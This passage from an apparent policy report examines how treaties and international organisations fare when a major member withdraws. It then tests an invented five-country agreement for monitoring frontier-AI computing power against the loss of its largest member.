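| Open Skies | United States withdrew, then Russia | Survives among the rest, with no flights over either | Members can still share images | Rules remain, with few rivals to apply them to |
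| New START | Russia suspended its part; the treaty later expired | Ended | Almost ended | Russia said it still respected the caps |
| Nuclear test ban | United States never ratified; Russia withdrew its ratification | Sensors work; inspections cannot start | Continues, including from Russia | Only North Korea is known to have tested since 1998 |
| Network of AI institutes | United States stayed but changed its aims | Never existed | Continues | Less emphasis on safety |

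Countries that stay usually keep sharing information with each other, but they often lose their means of checking the country that left. The entries on norms are the least certain and show a less clear pattern than the other columns.

### Four possible explanations

Members may stay in an agreement because it gives them something outsiders cannot have, which economists call a club good. A public good, such as a stable climate, benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that a right to leave undermines cooperation in organisations that provide public goods but not in those that provide club goods. The eleven-country trade pact and the substitute appeals court at the WTO fit this idea, because both reserve their main benefits for members and both have gained members since they began. The Paris Agreement does not fit,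 since no country followed the United States out even though outsiders share the benefits. Open Skies doesn't fit either, because the treaty has lost most of its purpose even though only its members can get the images. Reserved benefits seem to be a better explanation of why members stay than of whether an agreement still does its job.

Replacing a departing member's money helps an institution keep working only if money was that member's main contribution. The WHO and the climate secretariat both kept working with less American money. But European governments could not buy Iran access to American markets and banks, and more money would not let the members of Open Skies fly over Russia.

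Monitoring lasts longest where it needs no permission from the country being monitored. Test-ban sensors in other countries can detect a large explosion in Russia, whereas New START's inspectors needed Russia to admit them. But a withdrawing country's consent matters only if it is one of the countries that others want to monitor. When the United States left the Iran deal, the inspectors were working in Iran, so the American exit did not directly close any site to them.

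The explanation that fits the table best is whether the agreement was mainly about the member that left. Open Skies is a useful comparison because it lost two large members in just over a year. The treaty kept most of its use after the American exit but little after the Russian one. Its rules were the same both times, so they cannot explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the American exit helped cause the Russian one, and Russia invaded Ukraine two months after leaving.

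Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in sixteen ways, so at least half of the combinations have no example here. The worst losses came where the country that left was one of the main countries the agreement was meant to constrain and monitoring needed its consent, as in New START and Open Skies. An AI agreement that lost the United States would have both problems, since most of the hardware to inspect would be American. New START is therefore a closer guide to verification than the Paris Agreement, although an AI agreement with many members would leave more countries able to inspect each other.

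### How often organisations die after an exit

Famous cases may mislead, because exits that cause trouble get more attention. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* reports 387 withdrawals from international organisations up to 2022. They affected 90 organisations, or 17% of the total, so most organisations had never had a member withdraw. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits since 1914, which matches the sum of Good Authority's 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions. It also finds that withdrawals are not increasing, but if its data also stop in 2022, that finding does not cover the American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026.

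*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) is the most direct study of what happens after a member withdraws. It followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, and checked the results on data up to 2020. An organisation counted as dead if it had fewer than three members, had held no full meeting for ten years or had dissolved its secretariat. Organisations that merged with another or had a successor did not count. The study's statistical model estimates how much an exit changes the risk that an organisation will die in the following year, after allowing for size, region, purpose and other features.

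The study concludes that neither an average withdrawal nor withdrawals by several members raise the risk of death. That is a reasonable reading of the historical record, but the estimates are imprecise. For any single exit, the coefficient is 0.455 with a standard error of 0.711, so the yearly risk of death could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6.3 times as high after an exit as without one. The study therefore does not show that exits are safe.

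The finding on several exits also changed before publication. The earlier working paper, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, covered 1815 to 2014 and reported that an organisation's risk of death was about three times as high when a third of its members left. The published article excluded two small organisations in which the exits and the death were almost the same event. One was CENTO, a Cold War alliance that lost three-quarters of its members in 1979. The article also compared each year's deaths with the previous year's exits. After these changes, the estimated effect was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the earlier result probably depended on a few unusual cases.

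The exit of a founding member looks more dangerous. The published estimate implies about five times the usual yearly risk, with a plausible range of 1.4 to almost 20 times. The study's explanation is that founders may take an organisation's legitimacy with them, but they may also leave because it has already failed. Several founders left the Warsaw Pact before it dissolved, for instance, but the end of the Cold War caused both the exits and the dissolution.

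### Why a powerful member's exit seemed to help

Surprisingly, organisations were less likely to cease to exist after an economically powerful member left. In the working paper, the same was true when regional hegemons, the leading powers of each region, left. These findings would reassure the designers of an AI agreement if they were solid, but they seem weaker than the other results.

In the published model, the coefficient for a powerful member's exit is about −37, which implies that the risk of death falls to practically zero. Estimates this extreme usually appear when no deaths occurred in the group. Only about 0.7% of organisations die in a typical year. Even if exits by powerful members had no effect, 100 of them would be followed by an average of about 0.7 deaths within a year, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one half. The working paper has the same problem, because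 no organisation died in any of the 39 organisation-years in which a regional hegemon left.

Of the 51 organisations that a powerful member left, five (about 10%) eventually died, compared with a quarter of all organisations in the study. The two groups are hard to compare, because powerful countries may tend to belong to sturdier organisations, and an organisation must survive for some time before anyone can leave it.

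Exits may help an institution if they lead to reform or if the leaver later returns. The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which cost UNIDO a quarter of its budget. UNIDO cut staff and reorganised. Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, likewise finds that the changes that follow when members leave or threaten to leave often strengthen the institution.

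The evidence on returning members has a further problem. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that organisations tend to survive longer when a departing member later returns, and face a somewhat higher risk of death when the exit is permanent. But a country can only rejoin an organisation that still exists, so survival may explain the return rather than the reverse.

Even a firm result would be hard to apply to AI. The working paper's regional hegemons include Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Australia as well as the United States. The published article counts a country as powerful if its economy is in the top fifth of the membership or among the three largest, so a small organisation could have a "powerful" member that matters little elsewhere. None of these measures captures a country with about 70% of what an agreement regulates. The United States would probably also be a founder of any AI agreement,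 and in the study, founders' exits are associated with a higher risk that the organisation dies.

A closer parallel is the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produced the ore used to make aluminium. Australia, which mined about 30% of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave. The association also lost other members and money, and later dissolved. Australia's departure removed much of the activity the association was supposed to coordinate, as a US withdrawal would for an AI agreement, but Australia's share was less than half the US share of AI hardware.

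The data also leave out most of the agreements in the table above. According to the working paper, the Paris Agreement, the Iran deal and Open Skies do not count as formal international organisations. The WTO does, but it would be classed as healthy because it still has members, meetings and staff, even though its most important function has stopped.

### What the leaver pays in later cooperation

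Leaving a treaty can also affect how other governments treat the departing country. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, finds that the treaty's other members later ratify 7–8% fewer treaties with the country that left, while countries that were never in the treaty do not change their behaviour. Schmidt argues that members react more strongly because they experience the broken commitment directly and suffer its consequences.

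In the working-paper version of the study, Schmidt used United Nations records from 1945 to 2010 to identify 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave a treaty while others stayed. For each case, Schmidt took the treaties the leaver had already joined and counted how many of them other countries ratified each year. Schmidt then compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar non-members before and after the exit. This difference-in-differences design uses the change among non-members to estimate what members would have done without the exit.

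Over seven years, members' ratifications fell by an average of 7.9% relative to those of non-members. An average treaty had about 25 members, which together would have made around 368 such ratifications in that time, and the exit reduced that total by about 29. Ratifications did not generally fall before the exit, which makes it less likely that relations were already deteriorating for some other reason. The effect was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had many members, both of which would apply to an American exit from a broad AI agreement.

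The study has important limits. It counts a minor technical treaty the same as a major one, and it misses countries that stop complying without formally leaving. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, which an AI agreement might resemble most. The data also end before the recent American exits. Most importantly, Schmidt measures later cooperation with the country that left, which is weak evidence of whether the abandoned treaty still works.

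Public opinion may be steadier than relations between governments. In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements will the public follow*, Arias expects an American exit to weaken support for specific agreements mainly among Republicans, while support for international cooperation elsewhere remains largely intact. This could help other governments defend staying in an agreement, but public support for an AI treaty would not give its members access to American data centres.

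### Whether exit clauses bring more countries in

Daßler and colleagues see exit clauses as insurance that makes joining safer for countries that expect to lose votes. They studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more often in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that require unanimity. A country that cannot veto a harmful decision may need to be able to leave. For example, the European Union's future eastern members successfully demanded a right to exit before ten countries joined in 2004.

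This pattern supports the insurance theory but does not show how many countries would have stayed out without an exit clause. It also suggests that if the United States and China controlled the main decisions in an AI agreement, as in MIRI's draft treaty, smaller members would have the strongest reason to want an easy exit. Making them surrender their large chip clusters before leaving would remove much of that insurance.

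The length of the notice period may matter too. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined 86 international agreements and found that those whose members had more reason to cheat tended to have longer notice periods. Long notice makes it harder for a member to take the benefits and leave suddenly. The finding describes how negotiators design treaties, but it does not show that longer notice attracts more members.

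*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) tested that idea on 619 environmental treaties. In 2004–2014, the odds that a country would sign a treaty requiring more than twelve months' notice of withdrawal were about eight to eleven times as high as for one requiring exactly twelve months. For a treaty requiring less than twelve months, the odds were about a sixth or a seventh of those for exactly twelve.

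Only about 2% of the treaties, roughly a dozen, had more than twelve months' notice, so differences that look very large rest on few cases. In the data for 1994–2004, treaties with long notice were less likely to attract signatures. Negotiators also choose notice periods with particular countries in mind, so a popular treaty may owe its signatures to its subject or its other terms. The evidence is therefore too unstable to show that longer notice would bring more countries into an AI agreement.

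Familiarity may be a better guide to which notice period governments will accept. Peacock and colleagues found that the odds of signing roughly doubled if a country had already signed four treaties with the same notice period rather than one. About a third of the treaties used twelve months, the most common stated period, so officials might accept that more readily than the four months Finke proposes. But environmental negotiators rarely have to worry that a rival could overtake them during the notice period, and governments may think harder about exit terms when the stakes are this high.

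### Where AI differs from the precedents

Most of the earlier agreements gave the remaining members time to respond. The Pacific trade pact took almost two years to replace, and the sanctions on Iran returned seven years after the American exit. A country that left an AI agreement might, within months, gain a lead so large that others could neither catch up nor resist it. This could happen if its AI systems became good enough to speed up the development of better ones.

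Such a lead is possible but far from certain, because techniques spread and staff change employers. Still, the remaining members would have to plan for a fast outcome, so the usual hope of winning a country back would be much less useful. In the published study of organisations, the United States rejoined six of the twelve it had left. Its fastest return, to the International Labour Organization, came five years after it announced its withdrawal. A similar delay might not matter much to a scientific body, but it could last for the whole period in which an AI agreement was supposed to prevent a race.

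AI developers can also hide important evidence more easily than the countries in most of the earlier cases could. A new training method, for example, may leave nothing for outsiders to detect. Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but a country that left the agreement to race would have good reason to keep its best models internal, because releasing them would help rivals learn how far it had got. Other governments might then race based on a guess about that country's progress.

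Harm to non-members is less distinctive of AI, since any country's emissions also warm the whole planet. But every tonne of carbon dioxide that Paris Agreement members avoid emitting does some good, whatever the United States emits, while the benefit of a partial AI agreement depends much more on who remains outside.

An agreement that loses its largest member reduces risk less when more of the risk comes from that member. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a combined chance of about 9.6%. If four of them join an agreement that makes them perfectly safe, the combined chance falls to 2%, a reduction of almost four-fifths. If instead the developer outside the agreement has an 8% chance and the other four have 0.5% each, the same agreement only reduces the combined chance from about 9.8% to 8%. The second situation seems more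 likely if the largest member left because it wanted to take risks that the agreement did not allow.

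## An example AI agreement tested against the loss of its largest member

In this invented example, five countries, A to E, sign an agreement on frontier AI. A holds 60% of the computing power that the agreement monitors, B 15%, C and D 10% each, and E 5%. Members report what their data centres contain and let inspectors check. They also report serious AI incidents and share evaluations of new models. A secretariat runs the system on $100 million a year. Members spend money and give up some secrecy, but the agreement doesn't slow their developers because it sets no limit on training.

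### The main clauses

1. The agreement takes effect once any three countries with at least 25% of the computing power between them have ratified it. It continues while at least three members remain.
2. Members pay in proportion to their computing power, but nobody pays more than $30 million a year. They also add $12 million a year between them to a reserve until it holds $60 million. A member that leaves gets none of the reserve back.
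3. A member may leave on twelve months' notice. If several give notice, their exits take effect at least six months apart. The departing member and the others stop exchanging full evaluations on the day it gives notice.
4. For two years after leaving, a former member must keep reporting on the data centres it had already declared and let inspectors into them. It must keep other members' evaluations confidential for ten years.
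5. Members choose inspectors and the head of the secretariat by majority vote. If a post is still empty after sixty days, the deputy head fills it from a list that outside experts have screened. Inspectors stay in office until their successors arrive.
6. A fallback starts without a vote if a member leaves, declares that it is no longer bound, or keeps inspectors out for more than ninety days in any twelve months. That member loses its vote and its access to full evaluations, and the secretariat begins estimating its computing power from outside.
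7. A former member can return on thirty days' notice if it pays that year's dues, declares everything it has built since leaving and admits inspectors. It gets its vote back once they have checked the declaration.

If A never joined, B, C, D and E could start the agreement with 40%. If B refused too, C, D and E could still start it with exactly 25%, so A's absence would not give B the power that Russia gained over the Kyoto Protocol.

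B may resent the cap on dues, because it has a quarter of A's computing power and pays almost as much. In strict proportion to computing power, A would pay $60 million. With the cap, A pays $30 million, B pays $26.25 million, C and D pay $17.5 million each, and E pays $8.75 million. The cap is a sum of money because, if it were 30% of the budget and only three members were left, they could pay no more than 90% of the budget together.

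The gaps between exits give the remaining members time to reconsider. If B to E all gave notice the day after A, the last of them would leave three years after the first notice. Members would find a longer wait harder to accept if they had also limited their training, for the reasons Finke gives.

For the three tests, assume that inspections take $40 million of the budget and that the cost of inspecting each member is proportional to its computing power, so inspecting A costs $24 million. Assume also that estimating A's computing power from outside costs $4 million and that the reserve is full.

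### A leaves with notice

During the notice year, A still files its compute and incident reports, and inspectors can check all the declared computing power. After A leaves, they can enter only the data centres it declared before leaving.

The value of that access would shrink quickly. Suppose every country's computing power doubles each year, and call the total on exit day 100 units. A year later the total is 200, and inspectors can check 70% of it: A's 60 old units and the 80 that B to E now have. After two years they can check 220 of 400 units, or 55%. Then the survival clause ends and the share drops to 40%. Even the 55% overstates how useful the access would be, because A would probably train its best models on its newest chips, which inspectors couldn't check.

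While these inspections last, the secretariat is short $34 million a year, because it loses A's $30 million, still has to inspect A's old sites and must start estimating what A has built since. The reserve would run out after about 21 months, three months too early. If A stopped paying as soon as it gave notice, as the United States did at the WHO, the reserve would last less than eleven months after the exit. The obvious saving would be to inspect A's ageing data centres less often.

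### A repudiates at once

If A declares that it is no longer bound and locks its data centres, the share that inspectors can check falls from 100% to 40% that day. A still owes two years of inspections under the survival clause, but nobody can force it to let inspectors in. A also keeps every evaluation it has received.

The money is easier to manage. The secretariat no longer has to inspect A, which cost $24 million a year, but because of staff contracts it saves only half of that in the first year. It spends $92 million that year and receives $70 million, a gap of $22 million. In later years the gap is $10 million, and the reserve lasts almost five years. After that, B to E could close the gap by paying 14% more, which would bring B exactly to the $30 million cap.

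B to E would continue to exchange all their reports. They would get from A only what its companies publish or must disclose under its laws.

### A stays and obstructs

Suppose instead that A keeps its seat, stops paying, refuses inspectors and votes against every candidate. It has one vote in five, so the appointments go ahead. A also continues to send compute and incident reports, which makes the agreement appear to be working. The agreement still formally covers 100% of the computing power, but inspectors can check only 40%.

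Without the sixth clause, obstruction would be expensive as well as misleading. The secretariat would have to keep inspectors ready for sites they could not enter, running a shortfall of $30 million a year and exhausting its reserve in two years. The clause lets it redeploy those inspectors after ninety days, which reduces the first-year shortfall to about $24 million.

| Test | Computing power inspectors can check | Budget gap in the first year | What A still reports |
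|---|---|---|---|
| A leaves with notice | 100% on exit, 70% a year later, 55% just before inspections end, then 40% | $34 million | Its older data centres, for two years |
| A repudiates at once | 40% | $22 million | Nothing under the agreement |
| A stays and obstructs | 40% | $24 million | Computing power and incidents, unchecked |

A member intent on obstruction could shut inspectors out for 89 days each year without triggering the fallback, leaving a hundred-day training run open to inspection for only eleven days. Members could shorten the limit to two weeks, but a cooperative country might then lose its vote over an ordinary dispute about access.

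The orderly exit costs the most money because it preserves the most access. It is also the only test in which the survival clause has any effect, and A has to obey that clause after leaving.

### Whether the survival clause would bind A

The 1994 Energy Charter Treaty has a much longer survival clause. The treaty protects foreign investments in energy and lets investors take governments to arbitration. Under Article 47(3), reproduced in ClientEarth's *Energy Charter Treaty Reform*, existing investments keep this protection for twenty years after a country leaves.

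Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty on 1 January 2016. Later that month it refused a production permit for an offshore oil field to Rockhopper, a British company that had bought the rights in 2014. Rockhopper brought a claim in 2017, and a tribunal awarded it about €190 million in 2022. Ciarb's *Case note* explains that the treaty's survival clause protects the investment until 2036. A committee annulled the award in June 2025 because one arbitrator failed to make a disclosure, according to Climate Case Chart's *Rockhopper v. Italy*. But Rockhopper resubmitted its claim, and IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission* reports that a new tribunal will hear it. Italy is still defending the claim more than ten years after it left the treaty.

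The clause has not stopped countries from leaving the treaty. France, Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom are among those that have left, and the European Union's exit took effect in June 2025. In 2026 the Energy Charter Secretariat (2026) received notices from Iceland, Ireland, Romania, Bulgaria, Moldova and Sweden.

European governments have also tried to stop the survival clause from applying among themselves. By December 2023 investors had brought 162 cases under the treaty, about 70% of them by an investor from one EU country against the government of another, according to Aceris Law's *What Options Remain for Investor-State Arbitration Under the ECT?* (2026). In February 2026 the EU and every member state except Hungary signed an agreement on how to read the treaty. Its text, annexed to *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2025), declares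 that the right to arbitration never applied between EU countries, so the survival clause had nothing to prolong. The agreement entered into force on 25 June and had four ratifications by September, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026).

Arbitrators may not accept the agreement's reading of the treaty. They had "overwhelmingly" rejected the same reading before, according to Cuatrecasas' *The EU reinforces its position against intra-EU arbitration under the ECT* (2026), although one tribunal accepted it after applying EU law as part of Swedish law. Early in 2026 a Singapore court upheld a £183 million award against Poland and found that the treaty did allow arbitration within the EU. Those decisions came before the new agreement took effect, so it has yet to be properly tested. The agreement does not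 affect the rights of investors from outside the EU, such as Swiss or Japanese companies.

The energy clause is hard to escape because private investors hold the rights. Rockhopper did not need another government to act for it, and a tribunal can award money that the winner may collect from a state's assets abroad. The invented agreement could copy this for confidentiality by letting an AI developer claim damages if A leaked an evaluation of its model. This would work less well for inspections. A tribunal could order A to pay for refusing them, but it could not get inspectors into a data centre, and A might consider secrecy worth the fine.

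The European agreement also suggests a risk that A, after leaving, might persuade a friendly B to declare that the inspections had never been owed. A should therefore owe them to all the remaining members jointly, so that B cannot waive them for C, D and E.

### Whether B to E would stay

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studies a similar problem in environmental treaties. He starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty between states. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must do better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would respond. Their response must also be credible, and a threat to punish a country that leaves is not very credible if carrying it out would hurt the remaining members more than doing nothing.

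Safety does not count towards this test, since B would still benefit from the others' care after leaving. Suppose each member gains $12 million a year from every other member's evaluations, which outsiders do not get. Subtracting dues gives each country's yearly gain from membership, in millions of dollars:

| Member | With A | After A leaves | After B leaves too | After both leave, with a $50 million budget |
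|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 21.75 | 6 | – | – |
| C and D, each | 30.5 | 16 | −5.6 | 4 |
| E | 39.25 | 26 | 9.2 | 14 |

The figures after A's exit assume an $80 million budget that B to E pay in full. All four still gain, so the agreement is self-enforcing without A, but B gains only $6 million a year. If A offered B anything worth more than that, such as earlier access to new chips, B would do better outside. C and D would then each pay $29.6 million for benefits worth $24 million, so they would leave too, and E would have nobody to share evaluations with.

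Automatically cutting the secretariat's budget to $50 million when B left would prevent this, because C, D and E would each still gain by staying. B could also pay less, though the others would have to make up the difference and B would learn that threatening to leave works.

These sums leave out the cost of revealing secrets, which could easily exceed $6 million for B. A group of four may not sustain full cooperation either. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) finds that the number of countries that can do so depends on the problem, and that for some problems even three are too many.

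Penalties could widen the margins. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) compares two treaties that tried them. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, banned trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. Members had their own reason to carry out the threat, because production would otherwise have moved abroad, but they never needed to. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its limit was supposed to cut the excess plus another 30% of it in the next period. But the country's next limit also required its consent, so it could hold out for one generous enough to cancel the penalty.

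Cutting a departing member off from evaluations is credible by Barrett's test, because the others would lose almost nothing by doing it, but it is a small penalty. Barring A's AI services from their markets would hurt A more, but B to E would lose access to the most capable models available. They would have more reason to impose such a ban if they had limited their own training and feared that developers would move to A, a situation similar to the Montreal case. If E left instead, a ban would be easy to carry out but hardly necessary, because E has only 5% of the computing power.

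Barrett finds in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riders then requires the harshest penalties, which are the least credible.

### What middle powers could withhold

In reality, the countries left without the United States or China would start with about 18% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, rather than the 40% that B to E have. But they make several things that American AI companies need.

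*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that nuclear export controls cover goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Withholding new machines would slow the construction of factories, but machines already installed would keep working for some time. American export rules also cover some equipment made abroad with American technology, so if the Netherlands or Japan tried to block sales to the United States, Washington could try to block their sales to other buyers.

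Taiwan could put pressure on the United States fastest, through TSMC. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 73% in the previous two quarters, with Samsung second at 6.4%. That market includes phone chips and much else, so the figure is only a rough guide to AI chips. The United States might be able to turn to Intel or Samsung instead. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had chips made with the newest generation of technology on the market months before TSMC's were due. However, Intel's was a laptop processor, and replacing TSMC's output of AI chips would probably take years. Taiwan's dependence on American protection is a bigger obstacle to applying this pressure.

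If South Korea's two big memory makers stopped supplying American companies, the shortage would be severe, but Micron, their American rival, would gain their customers.

A country can lose this kind of leverage by using it. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recounts how Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises against using these positions to apply pressure at all, because that would invite a confrontation. It says even a cautious coalition could face American conditions on chip sales and cloud contracts, or pressure through defence ties.

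In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains that includes Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to the draft, countries cannot combine membership of the group with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody outside the department knows whether it will send the letter. If it does, the real counterparts of B to E might have to choose between a safety agreement and secure access to chips.

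The members can more credibly threaten to restrict access to their markets, because they can do so gradually and it protects their own citizens. Brookings notes that the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. A hospital or grid operator may refuse a model that has not passed the members' tests, even if it is the best available. But restricting market access, like the EU's AI Act, has little influence on a developer that uses its best model only internally.

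Pooling computing power would reduce the members' dependence, but not soon. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) counted the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States in October 2025 and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. Those totals are far from complete, since OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million by the end of that year, but the ratio of nearly fourteen to one is a rough measure of the gap.

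They expected five large European AI data centres, with at least 100,000 chips each, by 2027. The European Commission did not open its tender for up to seven such centres until July 2026. The Commission is offering up to €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from investors. Five American companies are expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, about twenty times the planned total for the European programme.

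Most of the chips in a pooled system would be American too. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, for example. Renting access to American models is no safer. In June 2026 a US order barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

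### Whether a careful minority would only fall behind

Critics could argue that the agreement would hold B to E back while A moves ahead. Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries without frontier AI must either depend on those that have it or grow weaker without it. If the careful countries fall far enough behind, A will set the terms for everybody, and the agreement will have removed A's most responsible competitors.

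The arithmetic supports this if the members limit their own growth. Suppose A leaves to race and triples its computing power each year. If B to E keep doubling theirs, their share of the five-country total falls from 40% to 23% in two years. If they freeze it instead, their share falls to 7%. A freeze by B to E alone would reduce the competition A faces but would not make A's models safer.

The objection is much weaker against reports and evaluations, which do not slow anyone down. Incident warnings may save a developer from repeating another's mistake. B to E could therefore keep these duties whatever A does, and agree that any training limits they add later would lapse if A leaves. However, the remaining agreement would then restrain nobody when restraint was most needed. A joint frontier project, which Abecassis and colleagues recommend, would give the members more influence, but it would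 also add another competitor to the race.

Falling behind also matters more to some members than to others. E would not build a leading model with 5% of the computing power anyway, so it gives up very little by staying and gains tests it could not afford alone. B might still hope to compete, has more secrets to protect, and has the smallest margin for staying, so A would probably make its first offer to B.
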